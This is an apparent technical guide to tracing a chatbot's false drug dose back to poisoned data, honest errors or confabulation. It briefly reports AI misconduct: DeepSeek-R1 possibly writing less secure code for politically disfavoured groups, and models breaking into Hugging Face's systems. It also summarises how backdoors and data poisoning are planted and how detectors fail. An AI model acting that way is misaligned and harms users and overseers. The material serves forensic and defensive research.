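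The probability p falls from 0.99 to 0.77 when there are ten classes and a quarter of the poison is unlearned. Retraining without that quarter could leave p at 0.99, because the model would still learn the same thing from the remaining copies. Unlearning therefore exaggerates the effect of removing one copy among several. This can help identify one of several sources, but it makes the result a poor estimate of the effect of retraining.

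An attacker can also make unlearning much less effective. Rose and colleagues added random labels to the poisoned examples so that the attacker's answer was only slightly more probable than the others. If p is 0.15, unlearning the same quarter lowers it to 0.14, which is easy to miss.

Shan and colleagues' method would work poorly if applied directly to language models. It would train the model to give every token in its vocabulary equal probability throughout a leaflet, but a model that had never been trained on the leaflet would still predict most of its ordinary words.

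Unlearning could also make a confabulation look like a learned falsehood. Training a model away from "the maximum dose of dolvarine is 200 mg" should make that sentence less likely even if the model had confabulated it. Newly written leaflets with the same false claim are a better control than unrelated leaflets, which wouldn't reveal the problem. If unlearning the new leaflets lowers the probability of the false dose just as much, the first result is weak evidence that the original leaflets were the source.

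### Choosing the group to remove: GAS and UTrace

Gradient scores need far less computation than repeated retraining, but most of them overlook examples that the model has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, correct this with a score called GAS, which divides each gradient by its length:

score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × cosine similarity of the two gradients

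Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) for the false answer, (0.03, 0.04) for a false leaflet the model has learned well, and (5, −1) for a page of garbled text. The dot product with the answer's gradient is 0.25 for the leaflet and 11 for the garbled page, so the garbled page ranks first. Cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths, is 1.0 for the leaflet and 0.43 for the garbled page, so the leaflet ranks first.

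Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the correction, which rescales gradients to equal length, by adding 150 handwritten digits to 10,000 photographs. When the model classified new digits, older influence methods failed to rank the added digits highly, although little else in the data could have taught it to recognise digits. Rescaling improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 25 times. They then used the scores to remove the suspect examples. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that, with text, equal-length gradients can also favour short fragments.

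UTrace applies the same kind of score to whole data suppliers. It averages only the highest scores among each supplier's examples, so that thousands of clean examples don't lower the average and hide a few poisoned ones. To set a threshold, Rose and colleagues train models on clean data, calculate the scores for those models' ordinary mistakes, and choose a cutoff that gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of malicious suppliers that each method caught when four of ten were malicious.

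| Attack on an image classifier | Unlearning | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | 100% | 95% |
| Visible trigger with random labels added | 0% | 95% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup of images | 2% | 24% |
| Hidden trigger, with correct labels | 9% | 0.2% |
| One chosen image, with correct labels | 0% | 0% |

UTrace does clearly better in the second row, but neither method works well on the subtler attacks. When the trigger was a particular writing style in film reviews, UTrace caught 81% of malicious suppliers and unlearning caught 5%.

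An investigator could adapt the threshold by treating each website as a supplier and the model's wrong doses for other obscure drugs as the ordinary mistakes. The investigator could then retrain the model without the sites whose scores exceed the threshold, since the scores alone wouldn't confirm that those sites caused the false statement.

### Removal tests on language models

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, traced factual errors to noisy training examples and then retrained without them. They used BART, a small language model, to summarise news articles. Their method starts with a few wrong summaries and corrected versions of each. It trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the wrong summaries and another copy on the corrected ones, then scores every training example:

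score = loss in the corrected copy − loss in the wrong copy

A training summary that contains the same kind of error gets a high score because its loss is lower under the wrong copy than under the other copy. If its losses are 2.3 under the wrong copy and 2.9 under the other, it scores the difference, 0.6, while an unrelated summary with losses of 2.39 and 2.40 scores 0.01. The researchers then train a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to find more errors of the same kind.

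They first planted errors by swapping names, such as China for England. The method used five wrong summaries per swap and reached a mean average precision of 0.93, compared with 0.13 for keyword search and 0.03 for TracIn. The comparison with a corrected summary was essential, because without it the precision score for one swap fell from 0.96 to 0.18.

The more realistic test used *New York Times* articles and real errors, in which a summary named a person whom the article didn't mention.

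| Training examples removed | Summaries with such a name |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 20,000 chosen by the contrastive method | 11.9% |
| 50,000 chosen by the contrastive method | 5.2% |
| 50,000 chosen by TracIn | 17.9% |
| 23,000 chosen by a program that detects such names | 7.1% |

The TracIn result acts as an unplanned control, since removing 50,000 other examples barely changed the error rate. The larger contrastive removal also made the summaries match the human-written ones slightly less well. On restaurant descriptions, removal cut the rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%.

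These experiments removed a general habit of adding unsupported names, not one false claim. They also involved fine-tuning, where retraining is affordable. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sources of particular facts from pretraining data, but the facts were true and the models were small. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained from scratch to study word-for-word completion. None of these experiments confirmed the source of a false claim in the pretraining data of a commercial-size chatbot, though a developer could have run such a test without publishing it.

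### Learned, made up or planted

A confabulated claim has no source document to delete, so a successful removal is good evidence against confabulation, but only if the removed documents state the claim. If the false dose disappears after the investigator removes an accurate page about a 200 mg pack, the model needed that page to produce the false dose, but it still made up the limit by misusing a true fact. Large removals have a similar problem, as in the *New York Times* experiment. The deleted summaries probably taught the model to add unsupported names, and could have done so even if few of them contained the names it later invented. The test best distinguishes confabulation from bad data when the removed group is small and every document in it gives the false dose.

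The result is harder to interpret if the retrained model still makes the false statement. The model may have confabulated, or the search may have missed some copies. The investigator can again check the search on an obscure true fact, this time by removing the sources it finds and retraining. If the model still gives that fact, the search is probably missing sources, and the failed removal is weak evidence of confabulation.

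Even a perfect removal test can't show intent, because removing planted leaflets would produce the same drop as removing badly scanned ones with the same text. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs an error so that the tracing program traces it to an innocent supplier. They want reliable records of where the data came from and a person to confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

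## Decide whether false data were planted or honest mistakes

If removing the forty leaflets stops the chatbot from giving 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine, the investigator knows where the false dose came from, but not whether anyone planted it. Researchers have built many programs that detect poisoned training data, but these programs look for suspicious patterns that honest data can also contain, so flagging the leaflets would not prove that someone planted the dose.

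### Planted and natural patterns look alike

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no program can tell a planted trigger from a natural pattern without assumptions about the attack or the data. They worked with image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to label pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. A photo collection that happened to include many cats in hats could have had the same effect.

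A trigger can also exist when nobody has tampered with the data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture could make a model trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers worked the same way on another dataset.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one program that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of test reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image model misclassify 94% of 50,000 test images. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the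 315.

Tao and colleagues assumed that the downloaded models were clean, so a few of the 315 backdoors could in principle have been planted. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, similarly explain that a model can learn a natural backdoor when a strong pattern in clean data goes with a single label.

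A trigger for the false dolvarine dose could also have an innocent origin. Suppose one hospital's software adds "Formulary ref. 7B" to every note, and its staff once copied a misprinted dose of 200 mg into several hundred of them. A model fine-tuned on those notes could learn to state that dose whenever the line appears. A scanner might then correctly detect a backdoor even though nobody had attacked the model.

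### Assumptions that separate them

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions they make and explain how each one can fail.

| Assumption | What the defence does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples produce unusual hidden states | Looks for outliers | The attacker designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | Searches for such patterns | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
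| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Removes examples that don't help | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Important natural patterns appear in more examples than an attacker could alter | Trains a model that a few altered examples can't change | Useful patterns are rare |

The last failure is a serious problem for obscure drugs. If the corpus contains only three correct leaflets about dolvarine, a defence that ignores any claim made in fewer than fifty documents will ignore the correct dose along with the false one.

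Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. They define strength as how much the model's output changes when one more training example contains the pattern:

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score on examples with the pattern when k training examples contain it. In the simple model, each dose's probability equals its share of the leaflets. With three correct leaflets, the first false one raises the probability of 200 mg from 0% to 25%, while the fortieth raises it by only 0.17 percentage points.

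To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small image models for each of eight attacks, using random parts of a poisoned dataset. They then removed the 10% of examples that their method found most suspicious (20% for one attack) and retrained. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. In one case, the calculation at first worked poorly because each random half of the data already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding more made no difference. Using smaller parts fixed this.

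The method finds the strongest pattern, whatever its origin. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that it would not pick out the planted pattern if a natural one were stronger. Strength helps to find documents that may have caused an error, but it can't show whether they were planted, because a misprint copied onto forty websites would be as strong a pattern as forty planted leaflets.

The secret-key backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* would be very hard to explain as an accident, because anyone who finds a natural weakness can exploit it without a key. The backdoors also need much smaller changes to the input. For an input of d numbers, exploiting a natural weakness typically takes a change of about √d, or 100 if d is 10,000. With a key, the change is about d raised to a small power, or about 2.5 if the power is 0.1. But an investigator is unlikely to find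 such a backdoor without the key.

### Evidence from outside the model

Even a deliberately false leaflet counts as poisoned data only if its author meant it to influence a model. *Generative AI and health misinformation* gives vaccine scepticism and alternative cancer treatments as examples of existing health myths that models repeat. People who post such claims may believe them, or may want to deceive patients without thinking about language models.

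The evidence for intent comes mostly from publication records, and each kind can mislead.

| Evidence | Why it suggests planting | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher has no connection with medicine | It had no obvious reason to publish a drug leaflet | Many sites copy any text that attracts advertising |
| The false dose first appeared just before the training cut-off | Someone may have wanted it in the next model | An archive's first copy can be much later than the original |
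| Unrelated sites carry near-identical text | One person may control them | They may all use the same drug database |
| New accounts posted the claim | Someone may have created them for the purpose | Moving a site to new software can reset account dates |
| Edits came just before a data snapshot | The editor may have known the schedule | Routine updates can follow the same calendar |
| The text is invisible to human visitors | It seems to be meant for software | It may be a canary, text for screen readers or search-engine spam |
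| Somebody gains from the false dose | There is a motive | Most errors help someone, and a rival may be framing them |
| A log shows who added the file | Few people had access | The account may be shared, or the upload automatic |

An investigator should check a page's code for hidden text, which could be missed in a browser, and save the code as well as a picture of the page. NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the *Nature Medicine* poisoning study by Alber and colleagues, reports that the team showed how false articles could be present in a page's code without being visible to readers.

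Someone other than the page's owner may also have written the false claim. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that visitors leave on other people's websites. They suggest that developers compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat new comments as a higher risk. An investigator can make the same comparison to estimate when "200 mg" appeared and see whether it was in the leaflet or in a comment below it. A new comment is only weak evidence of planting, since ordinary readers often post comments between crawls.

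Timing is more informative when it repeats. Suppose a data provider copies an online encyclopedia on two published dates each month. About one edit in 15 will fall on the day before a copy by chance, so one such edit means little. If a person changed the dose in four different months, the probability that all four changes fell on those days by chance would be about 1 in 50,000, assuming the edits were independent. But if the editor always updates drug pages at the end of the month, that habit is a much simpler explanation for the timing.

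For curated or fine-tuning data, the version history may show the change from 20 mg to 200 mg. The investigator should check what else changed at the same time. If one account altered only the dolvarine dose in forty files, it is reasonable to suspect sabotage. If the same operation multiplied the doses of thirty other drugs by ten, a faulty conversion program is more likely.

### Establishing an innocent origin

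The faulty scan behind "vegetative electron microscopy" is a good example of a documented honest mistake, because the original pages survive and are far too old for anyone to have written them to influence a language model.

An investigator can look for similar evidence in the dolvarine leaflets. If scanning software turned "20.0 mg" into "200 mg", the original paper leaflet should still have the decimal point. The software probably lost other decimal points in the same file, so a tablet weight of "1.5 g" might have become "15 g". Websites that copied the file should repeat those errors. A saboteur would have little reason to change the tablet weight, although a careful one might do so to make the leaflet look badly scanned.

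A false claim that began as an honest mistake can still be spread on purpose. For example, someone could find a misprinted leaflet and deliberately post it on hundreds of sites before the next crawl. The investigator needs to explain both how the original error happened and how the copies spread.

### How feasible is planting?

An investigator's initial suspicion should depend partly on how hard it is to plant false data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each of their models, regardless of size. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

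The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is much easier to recognise than one wrong dose, and there are no correct documents to counteract it. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German gradually weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

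Graf and colleagues estimated whether planted comments would reach the training data at all. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, then replaced real comments with planted text in stored copies and ran the pages through the filters used for an open training dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages that have comments, the second is the chance that a planted comment survives text extraction, and the third is the chance that the page passes the filters. If someone planted a comment on every page that had comments, about 0.13% of crawled pages would therefore carry one into the training data. The researchers did not post on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would probably block some attempts. Other developers' filters could give a different result.

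Graf and colleagues use Souly and colleagues' threshold of 250 poisoned documents to estimate the effort an attack would take. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 pages into the data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,300 would have comments. Those comments would leave an investigator plenty of evidence. But if the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments may be far too few, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

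The researchers also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the models' preference for the favoured company, compared with clean models, when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Weights | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
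|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models, even though it didn't specifically correct the planted claims. The effects left in the two largest models are small compared with the differences between clean models, which scored between 51.3% and 56.5% after fine-tuning. With a hundredth as much planted text, the largest model's preference still rose by 11.2 points in pretraining, but only 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. These models are much smaller than commercial chatbots, and a preference between car makers may not behave like a false dose.

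The *Nature Medicine* study is closer to the dolvarine case. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the planted misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%. This modest increase across many questions doesn't show that an attacker could reliably make a model give one chosen dose. Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's medical claims against a database of known relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a program could flag the false dose, but it would also flag an honest misprint.

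All these results come from experiments or simulations, not from confirmed poisoning of a deployed model's training data. NYU Langone's article explains that the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training dataset, but it also describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4", which could suggest that they poisoned deployed models. In the Pravda network and bixonimania cases, people did put false text online, but neither is confirmed to have reached a deployed chatbot through training. Confirmed cases may exist elsewhere, and a developer that found planted leaflets could delete them without telling anyone.

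Planting is therefore feasible enough that an investigator shouldn't dismiss it, but these experiments don't show how often it happens. If a model gives the wrong dose for an obscure drug, an honest error in the data is usually the better starting assumption, because it doesn't require someone with a motive, a plan and enough copies of the false dose to affect the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

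CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a case in which the available evidence couldn't show whether a model's behavior was intended. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, on 50 programming tasks. It added 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer to the model's instructions and ran each task five times with each combination. The share of answers containing vulnerable code was 19% without any added details and 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet.

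This is an increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked an especially bad result, because it didn't give the rates for other prompts about Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

A rough calculation supports that concern. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also had 250 answers and all answers were independent, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases that large. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs. Several increases on related topics would be harder to explain by chance, but outsiders would need the full results to check.

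In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the experiment with several versions of the tasks and the scoring but did not find the effect. This is weak evidence against the original result, because CrowdStrike had left out many details and the people repeating the experiment had no security background. In one of their experiments, 85% of the answers were rated vulnerable even without any sensitive words, which left little room for an increase.

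Even if the effect is real, it has several possible causes. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, from Tom's Hardware, lists some that the *Washington Post* raised about earlier CrowdStrike results. DeepSeek might be sabotaging groups that the Chinese government opposes. The model might have learned from worse code for some regions than for others. It might also have come to treat certain groups as rebels and given them worse code without anyone intending it.

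If the explanation based on regional code is right, the model should also write worse code for other places with few programmers. CrowdStrike's published list of locations has no small, politically neutral region, so the experiment can't test this. In the earlier results, 42.1% of the code for an Islamic State project had flaws, compared with 22.8% for an ordinary control system. Either a learned negative association or deliberate sabotage could explain that difference.

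CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave badly elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply might have given it negative associations with certain groups.

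The model's refusals are stronger evidence of political training. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals came from the weights. But intent has to be established separately for each behaviour. Even if DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to refuse, that doesn't show that the company also intended the insecure code.

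Some readers drew stronger conclusions than CrowdStrike did. FDD (2025), an American policy institute, presented the findings as part of a threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Congressman Darin LaHood said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren, who quotes him, considers that reaction not entirely justified on technical grounds.

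Researchers could test the accidental explanation by training an open model on politically restricted answers that contain no code, then checking whether its code becomes less secure for the same groups. If it does, that would show that such an accident is possible, but not that it happened at DeepSeek. To find that out, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training files and the records of who chose them. Files that paired the sensitive words with insecure code would be strong evidence of planting, especially if someone had explained in internal messages why they were added.

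## Combine the evidence and write the finding

By the end of an investigation, there will usually be several results and none that settles the matter alone. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. It starts with a probability for each explanation, then adjusts the probabilities according to how well each explanation predicted the evidence:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ sum of (old probability × likelihood) over all explanations

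The likelihood is the probability of finding the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing one explanation's likelihood by another's gives the likelihood ratio, so for any two explanations

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### A worked case

Every number in this case is assumed, including the starting probabilities. The chatbot gives 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine in 19 of 20 answers. The investigator then finds 40 near-identical web pages that give the same dose, all posted from new accounts. Nobody outside the developer knows whether those pages were in the training data, so confabulation is still possible.

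| | Poisoned data | Honest data error | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Likelihood of 19 matching answers in 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the answers | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| Likelihood of finding the 40 pages | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the pages | 52% | 41% | 7% |

For the first update, the products are 0.009, 0.351 and 0.060, which add up to 0.420. Dividing each product by that sum gives 2%, 84% and 14%.

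The matching answers are nine times as likely under either kind of learned falsehood as under confabulation. They don't distinguish poisoned data from an honest error, so the odds between those two stay at 1 to 39. The probability of poisoning rises from 1% to 2% only because confabulation has become less likely.

The pages favour poisoning over an honest error by a ratio of 50, which changes the odds from 1:39 to 50:39. They don't change the odds between an honest error and confabulation, which stay at the roughly 6:1 set by the answers.

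The starting probability of poisoning strongly affects the result. If poisoning starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, and honest error starts at 39.9%, the same evidence gives final probabilities of 10% for poisoning, 77% for honest error and 13% for confabulation. Nobody has measured how often planted text causes a chatbot's false statements, so an investigator could defend either starting figure for poisoning.

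The likelihoods are uncertain too, because innocent copying can look much like deliberate poisoning. If an honest error had a 5% chance of producing such pages instead of 1%, the probability of poisoning in the original case would fall from 52% to 20%.

The probability that the model learned the dose from text, whether planted or mistaken, changes less, from 93% with the first set of starting probabilities to 87% with the second. The investigator can reasonably report that the chatbot probably learned the false dose, but not that someone probably planted it.

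### How forensic scientists report a ratio

Forensic scientists use the same arithmetic for fibres, glass and DNA. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) describes likelihood ratios as the logically correct framework for interpreting evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives detailed rules for using them in criminal cases in England and Wales. Most of its advice also applies to AI investigations, though it wasn't written for them.

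An expert who follows these rules reports the ratio, not the probability that an explanation is true. In the worked case, the expert could tell a court that the pages are 50 times more probable if someone planted the dose than if it began as an honest mistake. Concluding that planting is 50 times more probable than a mistake would be the prosecutor's fallacy, also called the transposed conditional. The odds of planting against a mistake are only 50 to 39, because planting was much less likely before considering the pages.

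A company deciding what to do about its chatbot may still need a probability. Its investigator can provide one, but should list the starting probabilities separately so that readers can replace them with their own.

The Regulator also provides a scale for putting ratios into words. The examples in the last column come from the worked case and from earlier steps in the dolvarine investigation.

| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the evidence is under one explanation | Example |
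|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No more probable, so it doesn't help | An influence search finds no source (about 2, for confabulation) |
| 3–10 | Slightly more probable | 19 of 20 answers agree (9, for a learned falsehood) |
| 10–100 | More probable | The 40 pages from new accounts (50, for planting) |
| 100–1,000 | Much more probable | All five retrained models without the leaflets give the false dose less often than all five controls (up to 252, for the leaflets having an effect) |
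| 1,000–10,000 | Very much more probable | None |

The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality set of data.

The source of a ratio determines how precisely an expert may state it. With good data, the expert gives a number. With limited data that others can inspect, the expert gives only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred", and the matching verbal description. If the ratio comes from experience alone, the expert gives only the verbal description and warns that other experts may disagree. The 50 in the worked case is a guess, so a real report should say "more probable" and leave out the number.

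An investigator could measure the other ratio by collecting obscure claims that the model is known to have learned and others it is known to have made up, then counting how often 19 of 20 answers agree in each group.

The Regulator separates questions about where something came from, what someone did, and whether that person is guilty of an offence. For dolvarine, the questions would be whether the false dose came from the leaflets, whether someone posted the leaflets to influence a model, and whether doing so was a crime. Evidence used to answer the first question may be no help with the second, and a court would have to decide the third.

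The guideline also discourages the phrase "consistent with" when the expert has only one side's account. Nineteen matching answers are equally consistent with poisoning and with a bad scan.

People who run the tests should have only the information they need. Someone counting false doses in replayed answers, for example, doesn't need to know which supplier the company suspects.

### When a test has had few trials

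A test's ratio depends on its false positive rate, which researchers often estimate from very few clean cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner, for example, had a detection rate of 88% in its main test and no false alarms on 13 clean models. Treating the false positive rate as zero would make the ratio infinite, so a single positive scan would count as proof of a backdoor.

Thirteen models can't support that conclusion. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent trials is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

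f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.21

The false positive rate could therefore be as high as 21%, so the likelihood ratio for a positive scan could be as low as 0.88 ÷ 0.21, or about 4. At that ratio, a positive scan would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 4%.

This is a cautious figure, not a best estimate. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the ratio would be about 18. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

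The detection rate may also be lower for backdoors with broader triggers, like the Harry Potter one that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. If the scanner detected only 21% of such backdoors and also flagged 21% of clean models, a positive result would not be evidence of such a backdoor.

A negative scan has the same limitation. It would cut the odds of the kind of backdoor in the main test to between about an eighth and a sixth of their previous value, but it would barely change the odds of a kind that the scanner detects only 20% of the time.

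### Don't count the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the results are independent once the explanation is fixed. Suppose the investigator counts the 19 matching answers, then calculates semantic entropy from the same 20 answers and treats it as a second test, also with a ratio of 9. The combined ratio would be 81, and the probability of a learned falsehood would rise from 86% to 98% without any new evidence.

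The correct calculation uses the likelihood of the second result given the first:

combined ratio = ratio for the first result × ratio for the second result, given the first

If the second result follows automatically from the first, its ratio is 1. A new batch of 20 answers to a reworded question would add some evidence, but less than the first batch did. Suppose a model that learned the dose would give consistent answers again 95% of the time. A model that made up the same dose 19 times out of 20 is clearly prone to that guess, so it might be consistent again 70% of the time. The second batch's ratio would then be 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, instead of 9.

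The other methods have the same problem. Two influence methods that use the same gradients may make the same mistake. Keyword search and search by meaning can both favour a page because it repeats the drug's name. The worked case treats forty copies of one leaflet as one piece of evidence because the copies aren't separate signs of sabotage.

Even in that case, the number of pages and the matching answers are somewhat related if the pages were planted, because a saboteur who posted forty pages would probably affect the answers more than one who posted four. The investigator can account for this by estimating the likelihood of the two results together.

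The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related results as independent overstates the evidence, and advises experts to point out conflicting results. An investigator who can't work out how two tests are related should use only the stronger one in the calculation and mention the other.

### Wording the finding

A finding should state what the investigators tested, what they ruled out and what would change their conclusion. It should also separate what they did from what they infer. For example, they might report that they searched the fine-tuning files for the drug's name and found no leaflet giving 200 mg. Whether they can conclude that the training data contain no such leaflet depends on how much of the data the search covered and how often it misses a source.

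The three findings below come from separate invented investigations. The first is from a developer with the weights, training data and logs.

> The chatbot learned the 200 mg dose from forty near-identical leaflets in its fine-tuning data. We retrained the model five times without these leaflets and, as a control, five times without forty unrelated ones. On average, it gave 200 mg in 7% of ward notes without the false leaflets and in 80% without the unrelated ones. We ruled out the system prompt and retrieved pages as sources by replaying the original request without them. We also ruled out confabulation as the main cause, because all forty leaflets state the false dose and removing them reduced the error rate to what we see for other obscure drugs. We have not determined whether anyone planted the leaflets. We judge the account records more probable if someone did than if the leaflets are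 copies of an honest mistake, but we have no measured rates. An older printed leaflet with the same error would weaken the case for planting. We would reconsider the source if further training runs without the false leaflets gave 200 mg as often as the controls.

The next is from a hospital that licenses the chatbot and has its logs and settings, but not its weights or training data.

> The false dose came from the supplier's model, not from our documents or instructions. When we replayed the logged request 50 times, the chatbot gave 200 mg in 46 answers. It gave the same dose in 45 of 50 answers when we replaced the retrieved pages with unrelated ones, and in 44 when we removed our system prompt. We therefore excluded the pages and the system prompt as necessary causes, and we also excluded the wording of the request. The chatbot gave 200 mg in only 3 of 50 notes about similarly obscure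 drugs, so it does not use that figure for every unfamiliar drug. We could not determine whether the model learned the dose or made it up. A search of the supplier's training data, followed by a removal test, could settle this. Our conclusion would change if the supplier had replaced the model between the incident and our tests.

The last is from an outside researcher who can use only the public chatbot.

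> The cause is undetermined. We asked the chatbot to write a ward note about dolvarine 50 times, and 41 of the notes gave a maximum dose of 200 mg. We found 40 web pages with that figure, but we do not know whether the chatbot retrieved them in a search, learned from them in training or never processed them. We ruled out only our own request as the source, because it did not mention a dose. We could not turn off search, read the system prompt or confirm that this was the same model that answered the nurse. We would revise this finding if the operator gave us the logged input and repeated the request without search.

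"Undetermined" is a proper finding, and it is better than choosing the most likely explanation on weak evidence. The Regulator states, "Apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". The finding should still explain whether the investigators lacked access to the evidence or had enough access but got unclear results, and it should be as specific as the evidence allows. In the worked case, the investigator can report a probable learned falsehood while leaving its origin undetermined.

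Choosing a threshold in advance makes it harder to overstate a result. Suppose the investigator decides to report planting only at 95% or more. Starting from the 52% in the worked case, further independent evidence would have to favour planting over both other explanations by a ratio of about 17. Starting from 10%, the ratio would have to be about 177. The operator can warn users about the false dose straight away, even while its origin is uncertain.

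### Whether the law requires a report

The main AI incident-reporting laws usually don't apply to a false statement unless it leads to serious harm. The table shows these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Start date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026, though the rules that define most high-risk systems start later | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for certain wider incidents |
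| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts harm as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A false dose could qualify in the same way if a nurse relied on it and the patient needed hospital treatment, but it wouldn't if a pharmacist caught the error in time.

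If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the draft guidance limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights. A patient's overdose would then normally fall under the separate reporting rules for such devices.

The start date is also unclear. According to the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists Article 73 as applying from that date to AI in certain regulated products. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws.

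Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On this reading, a hospital chatbot launched in 2026 probably has no Article 73 duty yet. Judging by the tracker's entry, not everyone reads the law this way, so a provider should get legal advice before deciding not to report.

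Article 55 separately requires the companies that build the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI told European regulators about the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. They argue that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. A false dose that seriously harmed a patient might have to be reported under Article 55, depending on which model the chatbot uses.

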